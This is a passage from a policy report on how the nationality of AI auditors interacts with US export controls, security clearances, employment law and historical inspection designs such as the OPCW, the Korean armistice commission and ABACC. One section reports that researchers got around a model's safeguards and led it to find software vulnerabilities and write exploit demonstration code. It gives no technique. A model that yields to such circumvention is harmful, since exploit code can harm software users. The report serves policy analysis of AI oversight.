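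The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or protected refugees, because they are not foreign persons. For everyone else, Commerce looks at the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. In an example from the BIS guidance, an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the UK counts as British, even when visiting Germany or the United States. If someone's status is unclear, BIS considers their family, professional, financial and employment ties. The State Department counts every citizenship a person holds or has ever held, so it would treat a British auditor who gave up Chinese citizenship years ago as both British and Chinese, while Commerce would treat the auditor as British.

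The developer needs a Commerce licence only if sending the same technology to the auditor's country would require one. The auditor's employer can matter too. BIS gives the example of an Indian on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Because the organisation still employs this person, BIS treats a transfer to them as a transfer to the organisation, which needs a licence even if the technology could otherwise go to India without one. By the same reasoning, a developer could need a licence to show an auditor on secondment from a blacklisted Chinese institute material that other Chinese citizens may see without one.

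Controlled technology remains controlled after it leaves the United States. A London audit firm that received some from a developer might need a US licence before sharing it with a staff member from a third country. BIS's *Deemed exports* calls such sharing a deemed re-export.

### Queries, weights and weapons tests

An auditor who only sends questions to a model has traditionally needed no licence, though the government challenged that position in June 2026. The export rules fit model weights better, because anyone with the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and enough computing power can run a copy. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, but the deemed export rule would not have applied to regular employees of companies headquartered in certain allied countries, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes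 Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the Trump administration declined to enforce the export control on model weights and formally removed it on 19 November 2026. A foreign auditor can therefore probably examine weights without a licence in most cases, unless the Commerce Department orders otherwise. The developer may still refuse access for fear of theft.

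Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to classify because the model may produce controlled information during the test. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes evaluators asking models to design pathogen sequences and write matching laboratory protocols. If a Canadian researcher gets a model to explain how to make ricin, the Commerce rules may apply. If an American evaluator shares a test about weaponising anthrax with a British colleague, ITAR may apply. Prompts and reports, like the model's answers, can contain controlled information.

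For certain biological technologies, Commerce requires no licence for nationals of the 43 members of the Australia Group, which works against chemical and biological proliferation. Nationals of other countries may need a licence, and getting one can take a month or more, while developers try to finish testing in weeks. The State Department requires authorisation for almost any foreigner, and its exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia don't cover information about biological agents. It has a policy of denying ITAR licences for Chinese nationals, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

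The table applies these rules to four auditors working in the United States on a test that produces controlled biological information.

| Auditor | Nationality under Commerce rules | If Commerce controls the information | If ITAR controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | Not a foreign person | No licence | No licence |
| Indian citizen who later gained UK permanent residence | British | Often no licence | Authorisation needed |
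| British citizen who gave up Chinese citizenship | British | Often no licence | Authorisation needed, and the former citizenship counts |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Chinese | Licence likely needed | Denial likely |

Cyber tests raise a similar problem. Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a model's output could arguably count as technology if it is necessary for using controlled software or equipment in an attack. This theory is less settled than the rules on pathogens.

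In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations to run chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests without individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records for government review. They also want BIS to confirm that American testers aren't breaking a separate rule against assisting biological weapons development. Without that assurance, a cautious firm might avoid the tests even with an all-American team.

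### The directive of June 2026

Until June 2026, the US government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

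At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality.

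Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code.

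On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations that regained access as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. A British engineer could use Mythos 5 again if employed by one of these organisations, but not if employed by a London evaluator.

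Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to expand the government's early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power to help test them. During the dispute, it changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship, which a company could use to enforce a future order against foreigners alone.

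The episode showed that an audit team chosen to satisfy every existing rule could lose its access within hours. Replacing its foreign members with Americans would not have helped in June, because Anthropic shut out Americans too.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited two legal grounds for the directive. The first was its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was its power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of use by the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither ground settles whether someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. The second is also an odd basis for barring a Canadian lawyer, because it concerns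 use by military intelligence services.

The main argument against the government is that users never see the weights or source code. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power. The bill had not become law by November.

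The government could reply that a model's answers give away more than those of ordinary software. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that programmers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, and the deemed export rule still excludes object code. The government might do better to argue that particular answers are controlled technology, but the June letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

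Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, and the legal question remains unsettled. Legion seems to have the better argument for ordinary use of a model, but that argument would help less with a deep audit, in which people may read source code or examine weights. A developer that receives such a directive is also unlikely to keep foreign auditors working while it waits for a court to rule.

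BIS has since become stricter about remote access. Its November rule restricts data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant departure from earlier BIS guidance on cloud computing. The rule covers chips and doesn't make querying a model an export, but BIS could use similar reasoning in a future rule on models.

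### How British testers lost access without a ban

The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. The directive's wording covered it as a foreign government body, but it is unclear whether Anthropic made any special arrangement for it during the shutdown. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, noted that users in allied countries could now lose a frontier model overnight.

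The institute's clearer loss of access came after Commerce had lifted the controls. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic launched the model on 1 September without giving the institute access for pre-release tests. This was the first time Anthropic had left it out. British officials reportedly feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

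Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. When a company declines to share a model, a foreign evaluator has no official decision to challenge.

An audit contract could deal with part of this problem, although the developer could not promise to ignore a binding order. The developer could promise to show the auditor each new model before release, and to let the auditor disclose in its report any model it did not see. It could also promise to tell the auditor promptly, where the law allows, if a government limits access.

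### Security clearances and EU contracts

Some audits may also require security clearances, for instance if the team needs classified intelligence about who is trying to steal a model. In the United States, Executive Order 12968 of 1995 generally limits clearances to citizens. An agency may give a foreigner with special expertise limited access for a specific project, but only to information that the US government could release to that person's own country. The same limits apply to permanent residents, so the green-card holder in the table couldn't get an ordinary clearance, even though they could see any export-controlled result.

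The UK does not generally require citizenship for a security clearance. It relies more on residence, normally expecting about five years in the country for Security Check clearance and ten for the higher Developed Vetting. Some posts are open only to British nationals. A French researcher who has lived in London for a decade might obtain a British clearance, but the US government would not have to accept it.

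EU contracts mostly restrict companies, not individuals. Under the AI Act, the European AI Office can use independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models. Eligibility for such contracts generally depends on where the bidder is established and whether its country has a procurement agreement with the EU. For security reasons, the law governing the Digital Europe Programme, a major source of EU technology funding, allows extra conditions on companies in the EU that are controlled from outside it. Bidders have to check the terms of each tender. METR, an American organization, has a contract with the AI Office, so there is no blanket ban on Americans.

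### Screening staff by citizenship

It would probably be illegal for an American audit firm to avoid all these problems by hiring only US citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract required it. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum when hiring or firing. These groups are also exempt from the deemed export rule, so the firm has no export-control reason to reject them.

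People on temporary work visas have less protection against discrimination based on citizenship. But civil rights law forbids discrimination by national origin, including when employers assign work. A firm that accepted British visa holders and turned away all Chinese ones could be violating that law, even if it only wanted to avoid paperwork. It is safer to decide first which tasks involve controlled information, and then ask whether the person chosen for each one needs a licence.

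The firm still needs to know its auditors' citizenship for a licence application. BIS says this information normally comes from résumés or background checks and that its rules do not govern employment matters, so the firm must work out how to comply with both export and employment law. In California, an employer that commissions certain background reports from an outside investigator must get the person's written permission and let them request a copy. According to Just Security, a witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies don't want to show candidates a counterintelligence assessment.

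### Four ways to keep a foreign auditor on the team

The most direct solution is a licence. Each application for a deemed export covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that controlled information will reach someone else. The auditor cannot do controlled work until the licence arrives. Bloomfield and colleagues note that both agencies can authorise repeated transfers to named people over several years, so an audit firm should ask the developer to apply well before testing begins. Licensing weakens the auditor's independence because the US government can veto the auditor and the developer controls the application. A developer could delay an auditor it disliked by applying late.

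A firm can also give the controlled tests to a subteam whose members need no licence and hold any necessary clearances, while the rest of the team examines the company's governance, computing records and other evidence. This is quick, but a foreign lead auditor would have to sign off on results they couldn't inspect, and a foreign government would have to trust an American subteam on the most alarming risks. The whole team can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on written methods and criteria for failure, provided these contain no controlled information. The lead could then hold the subteam to those standards, but couldn't tell whether it had overlooked a dangerous answer.

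Supervised access on the developer's premises makes copying harder and may help the developer persuade officials to grant a licence. The developer still needs the licence, because letting a foreign national read controlled information on a guarded screen is still a release. Just Security recommends that developers log foreign staff's prompts to internal models and the models' responses. Similar logs of auditors' work would show the developer what the auditors suspected. To prevent this, an outside custodian could hold the logs and give the developer access only if there were evidence of a leak.

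Finally, the auditor could write one report for people who may see controlled information and a shorter one for everyone else. A foreign reader would depend on whoever decided what to leave out, so the auditor should write both versions itself and state in the shorter one whether the missing material would change the conclusion. Officials may need to check that the shorter version reveals nothing controlled, but they shouldn't edit the conclusion.

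### Vetting people instead of excluding nationalities

Excluding whole nationalities would waste much of an already small pool of auditors. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a finding that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their first degree in China. These figures describe researchers, not auditors, and some of the people counted are now US citizens, but audit firms recruit from the same profession.

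The alternative is to vet individuals according to what each person will see. Most staff would need only checks of their immigration status and government blacklists. Those who run weapons or cyber tests would also answer questions about regular travel to countries of concern, continuing contacts there and financial ties. The few who could copy weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. ITAR sets a precedent, since under certain conditions it lets organisations share military technology with foreign employees after screening them for contacts in countries of concern.

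Eleven US senators made the opposing case in January 2026, when they asked the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from national laboratories. According to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026), they argued that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services, and that vetting can't protect against pressure from the Chinese state. They have a point, since someone can pass every check honestly and receive a threat against their parents a year later. But a ban on Chinese citizens would not cover a naturalised American with parents in China, who could receive the same threat. Limiting what any one auditor can copy would protect against the threat in both cases.

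Vetting seems the better policy for most audit work, but it doesn't remove the legal need for a licence, and it gives power to whoever does the vetting. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence agencies to build partnerships with AI companies, which may include help with vetting staff. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive findings to itself and send the developer only a recommendation. That might be tolerable for an employee, but if an auditor is rejected on secret grounds, outsiders can't tell whether the reason was a suspicious bank transfer or an unwelcome report. Officials outside the agencies that buy the developer's models should make the decision, an independent reviewer with a clearance should hear appeals, and the audit firm, not the developer, should choose any replacement.

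## Choosing the nationalities of an inspection team

Even if the law lets anyone join a team, whoever assembles it must still decide which nationalities to include. AI auditors have barely faced this question, but governments have dealt with it for decades in arms control and international disputes. Some of their teams contain only people from uninvolved countries. Under other treaties, each side inspects the other, or two countries share an agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other. Expert panels, including two new ones on AI, divide their seats among many countries.

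### Neutral teams for suspected chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any of its 193 member states demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would carry out the inspection. Under the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the OPCW's Director-General picks the team, which may not include nationals of the requesting state or the inspected state.

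The treaty doesn't explain this rule, but the reasons are easy to guess. An inspector from the accusing country might exaggerate a suspicious finding or look for unrelated secrets, and one from the accused country might ignore evidence of a violation. Even if both behaved properly, each government could dismiss a report that the other's nationals had helped to write.

The accusing state may send an observer, who can be one of its own nationals. The observer can contact the accusing state's embassy throughout the inspection, and the inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings. The observer may also recommend things to check, though the inspectors decide how far to follow the advice. This lets the party with the strongest motive to look for a violation follow the inspection closely without writing the report. The inspected state decides how much of the site the observer sees.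 It may also refuse the observer altogether, but the final report will record the refusal.

No state has tested this design. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. The organisation has instead sent ad hoc missions to Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere.

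In 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK accused Russia of poisoning the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. This was an obvious occasion to request an inspection, but in March they used a milder procedure that lets members ask one another for clarification. Russia replied eight days later, and France sent a further letter in May, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). In Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, the chemist Marc-Michael Blum says an inspection would probably find nothing, because an ordinary laboratory could have made the poison and removed any traces before inspectors arrived. The treaty allows time to remove traces, since the host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands and may then take up to 108 hours to let it in.

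A fruitless inspection would also embarrass the state that requested it. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that a state would need "ironclad certainty" of a discovery before requesting an inspection. These reasons have little to do with nationality, so the disuse of challenge inspections is not evidence against neutral teams. But it leaves nobody knowing how well a neutral team would work under pressure.

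The rule has two weaknesses. First, it bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states but not nationals of their allies. If Germany alone had demanded an inspection in Russia, the team could have included Britons and Americans but no Germans. Second, the rule can exclude the people who know most about chemical weapons. Russia and the United States declared the two largest stockpiles, and an American request to inspect a Russian site would exclude the nationals of both. The OPCW already struggles to keep the right mix of specialists because it normally limits inspectors to seven years of service.

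### Neutral arbitrators

Commercial arbitrators have much more experience of neutrality rules. Two companies from different countries often take a dispute to private arbitrators because neither wants to appear before the other's courts. Usually each company nominates one arbitrator, and a third presides. The rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) restrict nationality only for the most important positions. When the ICC's court appoints a sole or presiding arbitrator, that person must have a different nationality from all the parties, unless circumstances justify an exception and no party objects. Each company may still nominate a compatriot.

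The London Court of International Arbitration has a similar rule, which the parties can waive in writing. The rule counts the nationality of a company's controlling shareholders as well as the company's own. Google DeepMind, for example, is a British company with an American owner. In a dispute between DeepMind and a Chinese company, the presiding arbitrator could not be British, American or Chinese without the other side's agreement.

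Disputes between foreign investors and governments often go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, part of the World Bank Group. Its convention requires a majority of the arbitrators to be nationals of countries other than the investor's and the government's, unless the two sides agree on every arbitrator. A three-person tribunal can therefore include one national of either country.

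These rules require far fewer neutrals than a challenge inspection does. A nine-person audit team needs only one neutral, the lead, whereas a wholly neutral team needs nine, which is a lot in a profession this small. The drawback is that the other eight may disagree along national lines, and the lead must then understand the evidence well enough to judge between them.

Discrimination law can complicate nationality rules, even in arbitration. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal held that employment equality law covered arbitrators, which put the usual neutrality rules in doubt. The Supreme Court reversed that decision the next year in *Jivraj v Hashwani*, because arbitrators are not the parties' employees. An audit firm's staff are employees, so a firm that wanted only people of neutral nationality on a job couldn't rely on that reasoning.

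### Who counts as neutral

Unlike most arbitrators, the generals who negotiated the end of the fighting in Korea had no institution to settle arguments about neutrality. From 1951 they discussed a commission of neutral countries to check that neither side was bringing in reinforcements. The American-led UN Command proposed Sweden, Switzerland and Norway. North Korea and China proposed Poland, Czechoslovakia and their own arms supplier, the Soviet Union.

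The Americans refused to accept the Soviet Union as a neutral. After months of argument, each side dropped one of its three nominees. The armistice of July 1953 defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not taken part in the hostilities. Poland met this definition even though it was a Soviet ally. The Soviet Union would not have met it, because its pilots had secretly flown in the war.

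The result was the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, with four members, two chosen by each side. Its inspection teams had the same balance and were stationed at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South. The Swiss and Swedes often disagreed with the Poles and Czechoslovaks about what the teams had found or where they should go, and nobody had a casting vote. In 1956 the UN Command made the teams leave the South, and inspections ended in the North too. North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995, by which time neither country was communist. Swedish and Swiss officers remain at the border.

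The definition failed because it was based only on what a country had done in the war. A country can stay out of a war and still depend on one of the parties for its defence. If an audit had to convince both the US and Chinese governments, Chinese officials could object to a British auditor on these grounds, and American officials could object to a Pakistani one.

The commission's structure made the problem worse because each side appointed half the members and had a strong incentive to choose countries that would support it. An outside authority could instead have proposed a long list from which each side struck names, or appointed a fifth member to break ties. Neither method guarantees perfect neutrality, but both make it harder for a side to appoint its allies.

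### Inspectors from the other side

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, instead of using neutral inspectors, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles. Each also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what came out.

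The design deliberately used inspectors from the opposing side, who were not neutral. Each government feared the other's missiles and so had a strong motive to find any that were missing. Its inspectors had worked with similar weapons at home and knew what to look for. Each government also got its findings from its own people, so it did not have to trust inspectors from a neutral country. Reciprocity discouraged abuse, because a country that obstructed inspectors could expect the same treatment for its own.

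By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. By then neither side had inspectors who could check, and the treaty had never set up a neutral body whose verdict others might accept. The United States withdrew in 2019.

New START, signed in 2010, used the same design for long-range nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and together they made 328 inspections before suspending them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2022 Russia refused to resume, complaining that Western sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace made it harder for its inspectors to reach the United States than for Americans to reach Russia. It suspended its participation in the treaty the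 following year. Ouvry, a French maker of protective equipment, notes that New START expired in early 2026.

Over thirty years, these treaties gave rivals more access to each other's weapons than most AI auditors get to a model. But access depended on relations between the two governments, and Russia withdrew it when relations were at their worst. The findings were also of little use to anyone else. A Brazilian official who wanted to know whether Russia was complying, for example, had to choose between Russian and American statements.

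Reciprocal inspection requires two sides with something comparable to inspect. A Chinese team could inspect an American developer while an American team inspected a Chinese one. The arrangement would not suit a customer or a small country with no frontier developer to offer in return. American export law would also be a serious obstacle to the Chinese team.

### Crossed inspections in Argentina and Brazil

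Argentina and Brazil used inspectors who had a rival's motive to check carefully but worked for a shared employer. Both countries had secretly developed uranium enrichment under military governments, and each worried about what the other meant to do with it. After civilian governments had exchanged visits to the plants, the two countries set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991.

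Argentine and Brazilian inspectors visit plants in each other's countries. They check each plant's records of nuclear material against what is there, take measurements and apply seals. They come from the two countries' nuclear institutions but report to ABACC, the joint agency, during a mission. Each country appoints half of the commission that runs the agency, and the post of secretary alternates between them.

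ABACC has worked for more than three decades without any publicly known case of Argentina or Brazil diverting nuclear material to weapons. Korea's commission has a worse record, although both bodies give each side half the seats. One difference is that Argentina and Brazil had already decided to stop competing over nuclear weapons. ABACC helped them prove this to each other, but it might have done little to stop a government determined to cheat.

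Two neighbouring countries on good terms could agree to overlook something that worries the rest of the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, therefore inspects the same plants as ABACC, the joint inspectorate of Argentina and Brazil, under a four-party agreement of 1991. The IAEA cooperates with ABACC but has to reach its own conclusions.

The two bodies' inspectors face the same commercial secrecy that AI auditors do. In 2004 Brazil stopped IAEA inspectors from seeing the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying their design was a trade secret. A compromise let the inspectors see enough of the pipes and connections to follow the uranium without seeing the centrifuges. An AI auditor might likewise check how much computing power a training run used without reading the code that made it efficient.

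### Quotas on the EU and UN panels

Inspections between two countries exclude all other countries. The EU and the United Nations have each set up a scientific panel on AI that has to satisfy many governments, and both have used nationality quotas.

The EU's expert panel advises the European AI Office and can alert it to models that may pose systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) limits the panel to 60 members. Each of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) should have at least one national on the panel and may have no more than three. The minimum applies only if the country produces a qualified applicant and the panel can still cover the necessary fields. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of these countries.

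The panel has its full 60 members, according to the European Commission. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives their appointment date as 1 June 2026. A panel of that size must have at least 48 European members. The limit of three per country applies only to the Europeans, so in principle the other 12 could all be American.

The quotas apply to the panel as a whole, but not to the small groups that do much of its work. For each task, the Commission may appoint a lead expert and two contributors. It considers their expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and any "security concerns", but it need not balance their nationalities, so three Europeans could assess an American model, or three Americans could assess a Chinese one. Votes of the whole panel are a partial check on these groups, since an alert about a model needs a simple majority.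 However, a majority of the 60 members is 31, which the Europeans can reach alone.

Members must also be independent of AI developers. They may not work for one, or have a contract with one that could affect their judgement. They must publicly declare their own relevant interests and those of close family. These rules apply equally to members of every nationality.

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Unlike the EU, the UN does not guarantee any country a seat.

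On a full panel, the UN allows any one country at most 5% of the seats, and the EU sets the same limit for any one European country. The UN panel can therefore have at most two Americans and two Chinese members, although most frontier developers are in those two countries. This gives other countries a voice but leaves the panel with somewhat less first-hand knowledge of frontier models. The UN also limits how many members can share an affiliation. A similar limit would be useful for an audit team, because five people of five nationalities are less diverse than they look if they all work for one consultancy.

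Neither panel has existed long enough to show whether quotas improve its judgement. Quotas also don't guarantee that everyone accepts the members. The United States, for example, voted against the UN's appointments in February 2026. The UN panel also reviews research rather than inspecting anyone, so its members seldom need the confidential files that make nationality awkward in an audit.

### How judges at the World Court vote

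Neutrality rules and quotas assume that people tend to favour their own country. The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, is a good place to test this assumption. It has 15 judges of different nationalities, and a judge may sit in a case that involves their own country. If a state in the case has no national on the bench, it may choose an extra judge for that case.

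In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Posner and de Figueiredo examined votes in disputes between states since the court's foundation in 1946. They found that judges voted for their home state about 90% of the time. If nationality made no difference and each vote supported one of two parties, the figure would be around 50% over many cases. They also found strong evidence that judges favoured countries about as rich as their own, weaker evidence that they favoured countries with similar political systems, and little sign that military alliances mattered.

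More recent work supports the finding about home states. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, found the same favouritism in cases from 2005 to 2016. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, compared judges' votes up to January 2023 with their countries' votes in the UN General Assembly, and found that judges tended to divide along the same lines as their home states. This fits poorly with the earlier result on alliances, and would worry anyone who relied on neutrals from allied countries. But Dyevre's estimates come only from votes on which the judges disagreed, so they don't show how often politics divides the court.

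Some of the 90% probably reflects how judges are chosen. A state that appoints an extra judge will look for someone sympathetic to its case, and that person need not be its national. Judges also decide legal questions on which reasonable people often disagree, while an inspector who counts missiles has less room for interpretation.

### National bias in sport

Sport offers a cleaner test because several judges of different nationalities score the same performance. If the Norwegian judge consistently gives Norwegians higher marks than the other judges do, the quality of the athletes can't explain the gap. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, used this method for figure skating and ski jumping. Judges favoured athletes from their own countries, and seemed to adjust how much they favoured them according to the stakes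 and how closely others were watching.

Braeunig's *National bias in international sports judging* (2025) reviewed 34 studies that looked for this kind of favouritism, and 28 of them reported signs of it. Most of the other six had weak methods. All 12 studies that used regression models and allowed for some judges being generous to everyone found a significant bias.

Where studies allowed a comparison, judges raised their compatriots' scores by 13% to 50% of the standard deviation of the marks that different judges gave the same performance. Zitzewitz later estimated the effect of having a compatriot on the panel in figure skating at 17.8% under the old scoring system and 13.7% under its replacement, but could not separate simple favouritism from deals between judges.

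Judges' bias toward compatriots differs widely between countries, which an average does not show. In a ski jumping study that Science Norway describes, judges from one country gave compatriots an extra 0.22 points, about 73% of the normal 0.3-point spread between judges. Norwegian and Finnish judges were much less biased.

One judge's bias has a limited effect on an average. If one of five judges raises a compatriot's mark by 30% of the usual spread and the others mark fairly, the average rises by only 6% of the spread. Ski jumping also drops the highest and lowest of five marks, which removes some of the most biased ones. But the 6% figure holds only if the other judges ignore the biased one. In some studies of figure skating and dressage, the other judges moved their marks in the same direction. Zitzewitz found that ski jumping judges compensated for a colleague's bias, though later researchers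 have questioned this.

How judges are chosen also seems to affect how biased they are. In figure skating, national federations selected the judges, who could expect further work if they pleased the federation. In ski jumping, the international federation appointed them, and bias was lower. Biased ski jumping judges were less likely to judge at the Olympics, while biased skating judges were more likely to. Zitzewitz (2014) writes in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* that some bias is "probably inevitable", which makes the choice of judges more important. For an audit team, an outside body could choose each national member from several candidates, rather than each government choosing its own.

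### From judges to inspectors

There seems to be no comparable study of technical inspectors, so we have to infer how far these results apply to them. Sports judges form an overall impression in seconds and rarely have to justify it. Auditors have weeks, record their evidence and may have a second auditor repeat their tests, all of which should reduce bias. It is less clear that technical measurement removes it. Braeunig found little rigorous evidence for the common assumption that national bias is worse where scoring is more subjective, and two studies found no significant difference.

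Much of an inspector's discretion lies outside the measurements themselves. A sympathetic inspector can choose an easy test, stop after the first reassuring answer or describe a serious flaw as minor, all without falsifying a reading. Sports judges' scores can be compared because they all watch the same jump, but nobody can compare an inspector's favourable result with the results of searches the inspector never made. Bias could therefore be smaller in the measurements than sport would suggest, and larger in the decisions about what to measure.

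The sports studies give better grounds for excluding the inspected side's nationals than for excluding the accuser's. Judges consistently helped compatriots, but they did much less to harm a compatriot's rivals. Only six studies looked for such sabotage, and the best evidence, from two gymnastics disciplines, put the effect at just 5% to 7% of the usual spread. A surfing study found much more sabotage in head-to-head heats, though it didn't adjust for some judges being more generous overall. The rivalry between the United States and China over AI is more like a head-to-head heat than a gymnastics final, so it would be rash to dismiss the risk of sabotage.

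Bias can also be unintentional. Braeunig describes judges and athletes who learn the same style in the same national system, so that a judge honestly prefers what looks familiar. Similarly, an American auditor who trained at San Francisco developers may find those companies' way of documenting safety tests natural and a Chinese developer's way suspicious. A declaration of interests would not reveal this bias, but a colleague trained in another system might notice it. This is a reason to use mixed teams even when nobody doubts the auditors' honesty.

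### What speaks for each design

| Team | Access | Expertise | Motive to look hard | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrals only | Easier for the host to grant than access for a rival | May exclude the two countries that know most | Weaker, though an observer from the accusing side helps | Good, if both sides agree on who is neutral |
| The other side's nationals | Very deep while relations hold, then none | High, because each side knows its own equivalent | Strongest | Each government believes its own inspectors; outsiders have little to rely on |
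| Crossed teams under a joint agency | Good where both sides have similar sites | High | Strong, but may fade as the two sides become friends | Good between the two; outsiders may want a further inspection |
| Quotas | Hardest to grant for secret material, since many nationalities would see it | Broad, but may leave out specialists from the leading countries | No particular motive | Wide, though a powerful state may still object |

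If only the American and Chinese governments have to believe the findings, they would have the best reason to do so if each side inspected the other or a joint agency did the inspecting. Inspectors from neutral countries become more useful when third countries also rely on the findings. Nationality quotas suit a body that sets standards or reviews finished reports, where broad representation matters more than access. They are a poor first choice for an inspection team because they would assign seats by nationality rather than by ability to read the logs.

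A team that combines a neutral lead with equal numbers from the two sides can make up for some of these weaknesses. The members from the accusing side would push for difficult questions, those from the inspected side would explain what the team was looking at, and the lead would settle disputes. This borrows the neutral presiding seat from arbitration and avoids the even split that paralysed the Korean commission. The evidence from sport suggests that the inspected side's members should not decide what to examine or when to stop.

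The lead will sometimes have to overrule one side, and a government that loses the argument may call the lead biased. Team members should therefore be able to publish a dissent, with their evidence, in the team's report. A reader in a third country could then see whether the members disagreed about a measurement or about how much risk is acceptable. Another team might repeat the measurement, but no choice of nationalities will settle a disagreement about acceptable risk.

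## How an inspected party accepts or refuses inspectors

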